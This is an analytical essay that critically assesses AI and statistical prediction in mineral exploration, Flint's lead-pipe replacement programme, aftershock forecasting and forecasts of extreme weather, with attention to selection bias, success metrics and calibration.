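Real exploration takes many holes, and the best place to drill the second depends on the result of the first. Mern and Caers designed a planner called Intelligent Prospector for this problem. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the planner uses a map of 32 by 32 cells and can drill, abandon the project or start mining at each step. The planner updates its probabilities after every hole and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run profit.

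In *Intelligent prospector v2.0*, Mern, Corso and colleagues (2024) from KoBold, Stanford and the start-up Terra AI extended the planner to handle competing geological hypotheses. They simulated copper deposits under four hypotheses, which combined one or two grabens (blocks of ground that have sunk between faults) with one or two zones enriched by copper-bearing fluids. Over 17 simulated deposits, the planner's decisions were as accurate as those based on a regular grid of 36 holes, and it used fewer than half as many holes.

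The researchers then removed the correct hypothesis. In one example, the planner classified the ore as too poor to mine and rejected a very profitable deposit. The value-of-information formula doesn't prevent this, because it includes only the possibilities that someone has put into it.

The remedy is to add a deliberately absurd hypothesis in which grade and thickness vary randomly from place to place. Geology isn't random, so if this hypothesis explains the drill results much better than every serious one, the serious ones must all be wrong, and geologists would have to propose new ones. The holes chosen by the planner exposed the false hypotheses sooner than holes drilled on a grid, which never exposed all of them.

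This alarm is sensible, but it catches only hypotheses that predict worse than noise. A hypothesis that is roughly right about how grades vary but wrong about where the ore ends could pass. All 17 deposits came from the same simulator as the hypotheses, whereas real deposits can differ from every simulated one. Mern and colleagues expect that in real exploration, all the initial hypotheses will be wrong more often than not.

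The planner also needs a goal, which in these tests was profit under a simple economic model. Small exploration companies often have a different goal because they depend on investors who provide more money after encouraging results. This gives them a reason to drill where a hit is likely, even if the hole would teach them little. Advice that maximises long-run profit could leave such a company without funds before the plan becomes profitable.

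### KoBold's results in Quebec and Zambia

Goldman and House report that eight of ten holes in Quebec hit nickel sulphide, a rate they call at least ten times better than the industry average for similarly isolated holes. The 95% interval for that rate is 49% to 94%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of land and the helicopter data might explain it, since the land was less than 20 kilometres from operating mines and the measurements had indicated a conductor at every site. A fair baseline would be the hit rate of a conventional team working with the same measurements. A hole also counted as a hit if it found the mineral, whether or not there was enough to mine.

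At one hole, the data scientists predicted a conductor between 130 and 170 metres down, and the drill hit one at 146 metres. The forecast was precise and correct, but its value as evidence depends on how accurate the forecasts for the other nine holes were.

House prefers to measure success in dollars per discovery. He told Roberts in *Getting better at mining the minerals needed for clean energy* that the industry spends about $3 billion for each discovery that becomes a mine. KoBold had made one unambiguous discovery, in northern Zambia, after spending less than $50 million. House does not track the number of attempts because he wants his staff to test and discard many ideas cheaply.

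That is a good reason to avoid hit rates, but one discovery is very little evidence about cost. If discoveries occur at random at a constant rate per dollar, a first success after $50 million is compatible with a long-run average from about $14 million to $2 billion per discovery. At the industry's rate, a company spending $50 million would have about a 1.7% chance of a discovery. If 60 companies each spent that much, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed, and the successful company would be the one interviewed.

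The Zambian deposit, Mingomba, is also a poor test of whether AI can find unknown ore. Other companies had found copper there by drilling before KoBold joined the project, and KoBold's $50 million presumably excludes what they spent. Mern and colleagues say only that their software "aided in the characterization" of a Zambian deposit, meaning it helped work out the deposit's size and richness. This could be very valuable, since a company must know both before it builds a mine. But the researchers could not disclose how they used the planner at Mingomba, so outsiders cannot compare its holes with those a conventional plan would have included.

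Rajive Ganguli, a mining engineer quoted in the University of Utah's *Secret weapon in the race to mine more minerals* (2025), says that many of the industry's "AI discoveries" are in areas geologists already knew, and that the technology works less well where data are scarce.

### Earth AI's 75%

Earth AI drills its own targets in Australia. In October 2023 Earth AI announced a molybdenum discovery and a success rate of one in eight, against one in 200 for the industry. The eight were drill holes, four at the discovery site and four earlier ones elsewhere. In 2024 the rate became 75%. Not Boring explains that this meant three discoveries in the first four attempts, where an attempt was now a whole project:

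| Project | Reported find | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Willow Glen | Molybdenum | Drilling |
| Fontenoy | Palladium, platinum, gold, copper and nickel | Drilling, 11 holes |
| Sandover | Lead and silver | Surface samples only |
| Fourth project | None | Drilling paused |

Adding Fontenoy's 11 holes to the original eight would have given two successes in 19, or about one in ten. Either way of counting is acceptable, but a rate per project can't be compared with a rate per hole.

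Sandover was called a discovery before anyone had drilled it. The surface samples were impressive, with up to 23.8% lead and 469 grams of silver per tonne. Tivan (2025), the company that held the exploration rights, announced in February 2025 that Earth AI was starting to drill there. By June, results were available from three holes totalling 1,396 metres. Tivan's *Diamond Drilling Program for Pb-Ag Target* (2025), a report to the Northern Territory government, concluded that the assays "do not support further mineralization". The richest metre of the first hole contained 0.66% lead and 11 grams of silver per tonne.

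Three successes in four attempts give a 95% interval from about 30% to 95%. If Sandover counts as a failure, there are two successes in four, and the interval is 15% to 85%. Watts (2025), in *Earth AI raises US$20 million for AI driven mineral exploration*, compares the 75% success rate with an industry average of 0.5%. Both intervals are far above that average, so the small sample does not explain the gap.

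Different definitions of success probably explain much of the difference. In an article republished by the University of Utah, Earth AI's finance chief said the company creates value by proving that "there are chemical concentrations of metal there". *Legacy uses AI to discover platinum in Australia* reports that the drill at Fontenoy cut 34 metres of rock averaging half a gram of platinum-group metals per tonne. An independent audit called Willow Glen a "robust exploration target" and recommended more drilling to find out whether it held enough to mine profitably. House's figure for the industry, about one success in 300, counts only prospects that become mines. By that standard, none of Earth AI's three projects had yet succeeded.

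The 75% figure appeared again in August 2025, two months after Tivan's report. Earth AI may have been counting different projects by then, since it claimed three discoveries in the previous year. One was a deposit of indium, a metal used in touchscreens. *Earth AI announces high-grade indium find at Kooranjie project in Australia* describes the evidence as rock chips from the surface, the same kind that had looked promising at Sandover.

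### Checking forecasts against wells

Oil companies record estimates before drilling and later compare them with the drilling results. Mining companies could copy this practice, which is called a lookback. Norway's petroleum regulator has made such comparisons for wells off the country's coast. The industry commonly finds that discoveries are smaller than forecast.

Some of that bias would appear even if every estimator were honest. Suppose a company has ten prospects that each hold 100 million barrels, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 million. If it drills the prospect with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 146 million. The bias grows with the number of candidates. Among 1,000 equally good prospects, the highest estimate would average almost 200 million. The top scores from a prospectivity model that ranks thousands of map cells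 will therefore tend to be too high unless someone adjusts them for this effect.

A lookback can reveal a large error fairly quickly. Suppose a company gives each of 40 holes a 30% chance of a hit. If those forecasts are accurate, it should expect about 12 hits, and the chance of five or fewer is below 1%. Smaller errors take longer to detect. Distinguishing a true rate of 20% from a forecast of 30% takes about 150 holes. A large oil company can drill that many in a few years, but a small mineral explorer may never do so. Several explorers could pool their records if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a hit.

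Drilling results are often public, but the forecasts needed to compare with them are missing. House says that nearly every country where KoBold works requires explorers to hand over their data, which become public after a couple of years. Before drilling at Sandover, Tivan announced that its two priority holes offered "the highest chance" of hitting an economically significant deposit, but it did not give a probability. The failure could therefore have come from a bad forecast or from ordinary bad luck on a target that was unlikely to succeed.

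## Lead pipes in Flint: digging to check the model

The city of Flint, Michigan, could check its predictions far more often than a mining company can, because the pipes were buried only a few feet under people's lawns. In April 2014 the city began drawing water from the Flint River without treating it properly. The water corroded the service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water mains, and lead got into the drinking water. The state and Congress later provided over $125 million to replace service lines made of lead or galvanized steel.

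Nobody knew which homes had lead pipes. The city's records consisted of annotated maps and more than 100,000 handwritten index cards. Replacing a pipe cost about $5,000, and digging one up only to find copper cost about $2,500. According to BigDATAwire's *How Data Science Is Fighting the Flint Water Crisis* (2020), checking every home and replacing every bad pipe would have cost $250 million.

### A misleading 96%

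Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, describe the model they built to help the city choose. When the researchers started in summer 2016, crews had verified the full service line at only 36 of about 55,000 properties, and 33 of those had dangerous lines. Officials had picked these homes for risk factors such as high lead readings, pregnant women and young children, and they chose the next 200 in a similar way. Early results from that round showed lead at 165 of 171 homes, or 96%, although the city's records had suggested 40%.

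This is selection bias, because the way cases entered the sample was related to the outcome. The verified homes, about 250 by the end of the round, were concentrated in three neighbourhoods. A model that predicted lead at every address would have been right for about 96% of them, but for only about 39% of homes across the city, judging by the final count. Another 2,000 digs chosen the same way would have narrowed the error bar without correcting the bias.

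A model that includes each house's age can partly correct for a preference for digging at old houses, but only if crews have also dug at some newer ones. The researchers therefore wanted a cheap way to inspect pipes at other houses. They and the city's contractors chose the hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up, exposing the pipe at the edge of the property. An inspection cost as little as $250, but 20% to 25% of inspections failed because the truck cannot dig through pavement.

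A small example shows how much a few random checks can correct an estimate. Suppose a town has 10,000 homes, 2,000 of them in an old centre. Crews dig at 200 homes in the centre and find lead at 180. Applying that 90% to the whole town gives an estimate of 9,000 lead lines. The town then inspects 50 homes chosen at random from the other 8,000 and finds lead at 10, or 20%.

Pooling all 250 results would still give 76%, or 7,600 lines, because the centre supplied most of the sample. The town should instead apply each rate to the area it came from:

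$$2{,}000 \times 0.9 + 8{,}000 \times 0.2 = 3{,}400$$

The 95% interval for ten out of 50 is 11% to 33%, so the total is probably between 2,700 and 4,400. That is imprecise, but it rules out 9,000, and the 50 inspections cost $12,500, the same as five wasted digs. (If the crews favoured the oldest houses within the centre, the town needs some random checks there too.)

Flint's city records implied that 10% to 20% of lines were lead. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* says the model put the share closer to 40%, while BlueConduit, the company the model's developers later founded, says representative inspections indicated about 50%. Both figures were much closer to the eventual 39% than those from the records or the first digs.

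### One batch at a time

Abernethy and colleagues organised the work as a repeating cycle:

1. The model estimates the probability of a dangerous line at every home that nobody has checked.
2. Hydrovac crews inspect a batch of homes, including some chosen at random or because the model is unsure about them.
3. The researchers refit the model with the results.
4. Replacement crews go to the homes with the highest probabilities.
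5. Their findings go into the model, and the cycle starts again.

The inputs included each property's age, value and location, the old records, water tests, and more than 3,000 state inspections of the part of the pipe visible in the basement. The records were poor but still useful, as 1,115 of the 1,489 verified lines they listed as copper were copper throughout. The main model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A second, Bayesian layer adjusts the predictions by area and pulls those for precincts with few digs towards the citywide pattern.

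A hydrovac check before a replacement costs $250 and avoids a $2,500 mistake if the line is copper. The check saves money on average whenever the probability of a dangerous line is below 90%, or below about 87% if a quarter of the checks fail.

The choice of homes to inspect also affects what the model learns. Inspecting the likeliest homes mostly confirms what it already predicts, while choosing homes purely at random means spending money on some that are easy to classify. The researchers proposed a variant of importance-weighted active learning, which selects uncertain cases more often. In the standard version, every case has some chance of being selected, and a selected case that had a one-in-ten chance counts as ten when the model is refitted. This weighting removes the bias from uneven selection. In their simulations, the researchers' method mostly inspected homes with a predicted risk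 near 70%.

They first tested the model on 1,606 homes held back from its training. It was right 91.6% of the time, compared with about 77% for a baseline that labels every line dangerous. It missed about 3% of the dangerous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. (The paper swaps these two error rates in one place, but only this reading fits its other figures.) They chose these homes at random, so many had neighbours in the training data. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) later held out whole neighbourhoods in *Getting the Lead Out*, the same precaution geologists take with drill holes.

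The researchers then simulated the replacement programme on 6,506 homes that crews had already checked. Their method raised the hit rate, the share of replacement visits that found a dangerous line, from 81% to 98%, and cut the cost of each successful replacement by 10.7%. But more than three-quarters of those homes had dangerous lines, so finding them was easier than it would be across the whole city. A second simulation covered the unchecked homes and gave nearly the same result, but its simulated findings were based on homes that crews had already dug, so it could have been biased in the same way as that sample.

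Real batches provide a better test, because the model makes its predictions before anyone digs. By the end of 2017, crews had checked 8,833 homes and replaced lines at 6,228, or 70%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of an article from *The Atlantic*. The head of the programme put the rate above 80% for the last few months. These results were not all due to the model, which influenced the inspections more than the choice of homes for replacement, as Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge.

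### The year without the model

In 2018 the engineering firm AECOM took over the programme and stopped using the model's predictions. By mid-December its crews had explored 10,531 properties and found dangerous lines at 1,567, or 15%.

The city and the contractor gave several reasons. AECOM signed its contract on December 28, 2017, after the previous team had left, so there was no handover. Its project manager said the firm had received only a "heat map" of the city, though the researchers say they had offered a probability for every address. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted work in every ward, and the project manager said the administration did not want to explain to a councillor why a district had none. Residents complained when crews did a neighbour's house but not theirs, so the mayor had crews dig at every house on selected blocks. She also stopped the hydrovac inspections after their small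 holes missed some lead. The project manager also doubted that people in Flint would trust a computer model's prediction that their water was safe. This was a reasonable concern, because the government had exposed them to lead for nearly two years.

Comparing 70% with 15% exaggerates the effect of dropping the model. The final count implies that about 4,700 of the 19,000 homes still unchecked at the start of 2018 had dangerous lines, so even a perfect list would have had a hit rate of only about 45% over 10,531 digs. Choosing homes at random would have given about 25%, though, so AECOM did worse than chance. It dug most in the outer wards, where there was little lead. From January to August, its crews found dangerous lines at 46 of 1,220 homes in the Second Ward. They dug at only 163 homes in the Fifth Ward and found dangerous lines at 156 of them.

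The contractor had inadvertently run something like a silent trial, because the model's forecasts for 2018 existed before the digging and the crews did not follow them. Webb and colleagues published the results for the five precincts where crews dug the most and the five with the highest forecasts. Crews dug in only three of the second group.

| Precincts | Digs | Dangerous lines forecast | Dangerous lines found |
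|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the most digging | 1,565 | about 300 | about 130 |
| Three with very high forecasts | 74 | about 63 | about 73 |

The model ranked the two groups correctly, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. In one of the five precincts where crews dug most, its forecast of 35% was exactly right. In the other four, its forecasts implied about 190 dangerous lines, but crews found about 20. Despite the random inspections, the training data probably contained too few homes from low-lead areas.

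The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that had sued the city over its water, went back to court. NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* describes a settlement under which the city agreed in February 2019 to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses chosen by the model. BlueConduit's *MLive*, a summary of a local news report, gives a hit rate that year of 64% for homes on the list and 3% for other homes. This is better evidence for the model than the comparison between years, because both groups come from the same year and programme.

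### Was the hit rate the right goal?

A crew can raise its hit rate by visiting only the homes most likely to have lead, so a crew with a high rate may still leave many lead lines in the ground. The hit rate also doesn't account for who lives in each home. A home with a baby and a 60% chance of lead might deserve a visit before a home with one healthy adult and a 90% chance. Officials used something closer to this approach to choose the first 36 homes.

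The hit rate does matter for cost. Webb and colleagues put the price of an unsuccessful dig at $3,000, so with a hit rate of $r$, each replaced line costs

$$5{,}000 + 3{,}000\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)$$

dollars. That is about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $22,000 at 15%. The saving is real if the programme will stop when the money runs out, or when the remaining homes are unlikely to have lead.

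The settlement eventually covered all of the city's estimated 28,400 eligible homes. If crews must dig at every home, a good ranking shortens the time that people live with lead pipes but does not reduce the number of unsuccessful digs. Suppose crews check 10,000 homes a year, and 11,000 of 28,000 have dangerous lines. The average affected household waits about 17 months if the order is random and less than seven if the ranking is perfect. Average waiting time would therefore have been a better measure of success than the hit rate, and one that residents could understand.

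Based on the likelihood of finding lead, the city asked in 2020 to skip digs at 180 homes in two neighbourhoods built mostly since the 1990s. The model forecast 48 dangerous lines there. That may have been too many, given its record in low-lead precincts, but three of eight earlier digs in those neighbourhoods had found one. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020) required the city to offer the digs. The judge held that the likelihood of finding lead affected only a home's priority and did not excuse the city from checking it.

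CBS News reports that starting with the homes most likely to have lead pipes prevented crews from working through neighbourhoods systematically. The simulations by Abernethy and colleagues had left out the time crews spend moving between homes. The programme ended in June 2025, after missed deadlines and a contempt ruling against the city, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. By then, crews had checked 28,000 pipes and replaced nearly 11,000.

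### Using a model to rule out lead

Other American cities now face Flint's problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that more than 24 million service lines are of unknown material, according to NRDC's *EPA Now Says There Aren’t 9 Million Lead Pipes*. A 2024 federal rule requires most water systems to replace their lead lines within ten years. NUCA's *Lead Pipe Replacement 2026* (2026) reports that the Trump administration decided in February 2026 to defend the rule in court. Systems must file a baseline inventory by November 2027, and most have until the end of 2037 to identify every unknown line.

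EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), guidance from August, encourages water systems to use AI and other predictive models if their state approves. In one of its examples, a water system inspects a random sample of unknown lines, finds no lead, and lists the rest as non-lead. By the rule of three, if a city with 30,000 unknown lines finds no lead in 300 random checks, up to about 300 of its lines could still be lead.

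This is a riskier use of a model than Flint's. Flint eventually dug even at homes low on its list, which would expose a mistake. Once an inventory lists a line as non-lead, nobody may ever have a reason to dig there. EPA (2024) explains that the federal rule therefore requires water systems to check a subset of their non-lead lines, though states can grant waivers, including to systems that have already done equally strict checks. Esri, a mapping software company, describes a good example in Auburn, Indiana, where the state required field checks of a model's predictions and the city's contractor chose 341 sites at random.

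Such checks are often missing. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (Sohail, 2026) examined 153 localities in New York State that had each used a model to classify at least 100 addresses. In 75 of them, all of those addresses were listed as having the same material. Most of these results were plausible or impossible to check, but in seven localities crews had found lead at other addresses they inspected. Five of the seven were the boroughs of New York City, which listed all 43,215 of its model-classified addresses as non-lead. Of these, 7,782 were in buildings from before 1940, and crews had found lead at 13% of the other pre-1940 buildings they inspected. If the same rate held for the 7,782 addresses, the city's list would miss about 1,000 lead lines.

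Selection bias could make this estimate too high, since crews may have gone where they already suspected lead. The city may also have recorded the model as its source only for lines the model had cleared, and sent crews to the doubtful ones. Sohail therefore draws no conclusion about the model's accuracy. A few hundred random digs among the 43,215 addresses would largely settle the question. If 1,000 of those addresses had lead, 300 random digs would find about seven of them on average, and would find none only about 0.1% of the time.

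### What a bridge lacks

Flint's method depended on inspections that cost a few hundred dollars, produced a result the same day, and covered the same city and the same kinds of houses as the next predictions. There were also thousands of homes, so the researchers could get some predictions wrong and correct the model before the next batch.

Dams and bridges meet few of these conditions. The outcome that matters is failure, which may take decades or never happen, and structures can differ in design, soil and traffic. A county cannot leave a random sample of doubtful bridges unrepaired to see which collapse. But it can use part of the method by sending engineers to a few randomly chosen bridges that its decision aid rates as sound. If they open up the concrete, they can check the aid's assessment of current corrosion, but not its prediction of how long a corroded bridge will stand.

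## Aftershocks, storms and floods: what physical knowledge adds

An engineer doesn't have to wait for a bridge to collapse to estimate what load would break it, because the laws of mechanics also hold for bridges that are still standing. Developers with few past cases can use such laws too. A physics prior is physical law or mechanism built into a model so that it has less to learn from data. There are three main ways to add one:

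- The developer calculates a relevant physical quantity, such as the stress that an earthquake puts on nearby rock, and uses it as an input.
- The developer makes the model obey an equation. A soft version penalises violations during training, and a strict version makes them impossible by design.
- A physical simulator makes the forecast, and a statistical model trained on its past errors corrects it.

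None of these automatically makes extrapolation safe. Crater, the formula used in the Columbia analysis, also had a physical basis, but its constants came from tests on small debris.

### 199 earthquakes

A large earthquake, or mainshock, usually triggers smaller ones nearby, called aftershocks. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues used physical inputs to predict where aftershocks would occur. They divided the area around each mainshock into map cells and calculated how the mainshock had changed the stress in each one. A neural network then used these stress changes to estimate the chance that a cell would contain at least one aftershock.

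On more than 30,000 test cells, the network had an AUC of 0.849, meaning it ranked a random cell with an aftershock above a random cell without one about 85% of the time. The usual physical criterion, the change in Coulomb stress, reached only 0.583.

The network had trained on more than 131,000 cells, but they came from only 199 mainshocks. It had 13,451 adjustable parameters, about 68 per mainshock. Cells around one mainshock share the same fault and the same estimate of how far it slipped, so the effective sample size for predicting the next earthquake is much closer to 199 than to 131,000.

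Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, replied that a single artificial neuron could do the same job. Their review of the field, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, explains how. One version adds up the sizes of the stress changes and has two adjustable parameters. Another ignores stress and uses only the cell's distance $r$ from the fault rupture and the average slip $d$:

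$$P(\text{aftershock}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0-\beta_1\ln r+\beta_2\ln d)}}$$

The probability of aftershocks falls with distance and rises with slip. All the models, from the single neuron to the deep network, had an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86.

The network's inputs explain why such a simple formula could match it. They included the size of each stress component but not its sign, which removed most of the information about direction. The network was left mainly with distance from the fault, and seismologists already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance. The Coulomb criterion was therefore a weak baseline. *Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) suggests that even this criterion might reach about 0.85 under a different assumption about how much stress the mainshock releases, but calls this speculation.

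Brendan Meade, the original paper's senior author, published a reply in *Nature*. The paper already contained one possible defence of the network. DeVries and colleagues had reported that each of three simple stress measures explained more than 98% of the variance in the network's predictions. If the network was meant to discover a simple measure, it succeeded, but as a forecasting tool it had no advantage over a formula that can be worked out on a pocket calculator.

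Weak baselines were common in this field. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 articles on predicting earthquakes with neural networks, nearly all of which reported success. Only 47% compared the network with any baseline, and most of those used another machine-learning method as the baseline. One much-cited network was scored on the share of earthquakes it caught minus the share of quiet periods it wrongly flagged. It got a perfect score of 1 for earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above, but its test set contained only two of them. When Mignan and Broccardo applied a simple frequency law to sets of ten simulated cases, the law's scores ranged from −0.4 to 1.

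### A decay law inside the network

That dispute is over, but aftershock forecasts still rely mostly on simple laws. Several operational forecasting systems use epidemic-type models, in which each earthquake can trigger others at a rate that falls over time. These models work well once there are enough aftershocks to fit them to, but forecasters have few usable observations in the first hours, partly because the shaking keeps instruments from detecting smaller earthquakes.

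D'Alessandro, in *PISAS v1.0* (2026), describes a neural network for this early period that uses the mainshock's magnitude and depth and three measures of earlier earthquake activity nearby. The source catalogue contains 368,076 earthquakes, but only 175 independent aftershock sequences met the study's requirements.

The network predicts two numbers: $N$, the count of aftershocks of magnitude 4.5 or above during the first 30 days, and $p$, which controls how quickly they die away. The model then inserts both into the Omori–Utsu law, a standard formula for the number of aftershocks per day:

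$$\lambda(t) = K(t+0.01)^{-p}, \qquad K = \frac{N}{\int_{0.1}^{30}(t+0.01)^{-p}\,dt}$$

Here $t$ is the time in days, and the count starts after 0.1 days because earlier records are unreliable. If the network predicts 100 aftershocks and $p = 1$, then $K$ is about 18, and the law gives about 40 aftershocks in the first day and fewer than one in the thirtieth. Whatever the network predicts, the daily rates are positive, decline over time and add up to $N$.

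D'Alessandro developed the network on 143 sequences up to 2019 and tested it on 32 later ones. Its error in predicting $N$ was 5.0% lower than the error of a straight line based only on magnitude. Both errors are on a logarithmic scale, so the line was typically wrong by a factor of 2.1 and the network by a factor of 2.0. Two other tests gave similar gains of about 4%, so the improvement may be real, but it would rarely change an emergency plan. For $p$, the network did slightly worse in cross-validation than always guessing the average.

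The built-in law kept the network's forecasts from contradicting one another, but an otherwise identical network without the law was about as accurate. The law could not supply information about $p$ that the inputs lacked.

The test was also easier than live use. The dataset left out sequences with fewer than 20 aftershocks and those in which a larger earthquake followed within 30 days. Nobody knows on the first day whether a larger earthquake will follow, and a reassuring forecast would do the most harm when one does.

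Enforcing a true physical law can even make predictions worse when the measurements are wrong. Suppose a storm drops 100 millimetres of rain on a river basin and 90 millimetres run off into the river, but the gauges record only 80 millimetres of rain. If the basin started dry, a model that strictly conserves water cannot predict more than 80 millimetres of runoff. An unconstrained model could learn from earlier storms to correct for the low readings. Because measurement errors can make the recorded data violate conservation of mass, a flood forecaster should test the model with and without the law, particularly on large floods.

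### Hiding the strongest storms

A physical weather model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Most leading AI models contain no explicit physical laws, but they still depend on physical models. Their usual training dataset, ERA5, is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Most AI models also start each forecast from a physics-based forecasting system's estimate of the current weather.

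Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five categories. Other versions lacked these storms in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

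The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The versions trained without strong storms from one ocean basin still had some skill there, evidently because they had learned from similar storms in other basins. All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, so the usual average scores did not reveal that one of them would fail on the most dangerous storms.

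Heavy rain in Dubai in April 2024 was a natural test of the same idea. An average of 60 millimetres fell in 12 hours across a box 100 kilometres wide, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted a peak of more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

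The training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers conclude that the successful models had learned from those storms, a process they call translocation, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. This evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because the researchers didn't retrain GraphCast or AIFS without the similar storms, which would have been too expensive. The main European physical model also forecast the Dubai rain well, so the event doesn't show an advantage for AI.

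A dam operator can therefore worry less about a flood larger than any on its own river if the model has trained on comparable floods elsewhere. A flood larger than any comparable one in the training data is much harder for the model to handle.

### Who forecasts record heat better?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with HRES, a high-resolution physical model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It counted a record whenever the weather at a location exceeded everything seen there in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records in 2020, although a single heatwave can set many of them.

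Most of the AI models forecast ordinary temperatures better than HRES, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old maximum.

Part of this pattern arises because developers typically train the AI models to minimise the average squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that tomorrow's high will be 36°C and a one-third chance that it will be 42°C. The mean is 38°C, so if the record is 40°C, the model will not forecast a new record even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A single run of a physical model represents one possible outcome, so it might predict 42°C.

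The choice of test cases matters too. Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicted extreme heat could look excellent. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of error for 2022. (The lead author of the earlier study was a co-author.) Their rates imply the following numbers for every 1,000 heat records that occurred:

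| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (AI) | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES caught 263 more records than Aurora but raised 878 more false alarms. It was therefore the better choice for users who consider a missed record more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. That might well include a health service deciding whether to open cooling centres, but it might not include a company that must shut down a factory after each warning.

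An operator could also get more warnings from Aurora by acting on forecasts slightly below the record. Biegert and colleagues found that the four models contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated the forecasts before scoring them and found AI models more informative in most settings. But HRES still did better in Zhang and colleagues' checks that counted false alarms, so the choice of score may not explain the whole difference.

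A better comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected ensemble AI models to have similar trouble with records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two such models on heat over land in 2022. The table compares these models with the European Centre's physical ensemble, with and without a learned correction. The middle column gives the improvement in the Brier score for record heat three days ahead.

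| Forecast | Improvement over physical ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble with learned correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned correction is the third kind of physics prior. It fits just six numbers for each location and lead time, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Four adjust the ensemble's average for bias and season, and two adjust its spread. The correction achieved more than half the improvement that WeatherNext 2 did, but it overcorrected. Record heat occurred 48% more often than the original ensemble forecast, and 28% less often than the corrected ensemble forecast. WeatherNext 2 was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure.

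The result depends partly on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's operational estimate, which contained 795,818 records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse than the physical ensemble. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better on records, by 7% to 19%.

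This is good evidence that AI ensembles can forecast record heat, but it covers only one year and one variable. Heat usually spreads smoothly over large areas, unlike extreme rain. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones and rain beyond the historical record. Results for cyclones in general are encouraging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 cyclones and found that two operational AI ensembles outperformed the physical ensemble, with a larger advantage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

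A model with good average results can still predict rare behaviour poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model that makes a single forecast, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall. But it did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

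### Running old and new forecasts side by side

Forecasters can learn a lot about a new model by running it beside the old one. Google DeepMind has published live cyclone forecasts since June 2025 and also sends them to the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters soon began using them. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe training the model jointly on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and only 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 cyclones. The model learned how the atmosphere behaves from the weather data and what strong cyclones look like from the cyclone records.

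For storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 kilometres for the European physical ensemble. Its three-day wind-speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American physical model. The average of several older models, which the Hurricane Center produces to guide its forecasters, is harder to beat. The AI model alone was clearly more accurate than this average on tracks. On wind speed, it was more accurate at short lead times but less accurate at long ones.

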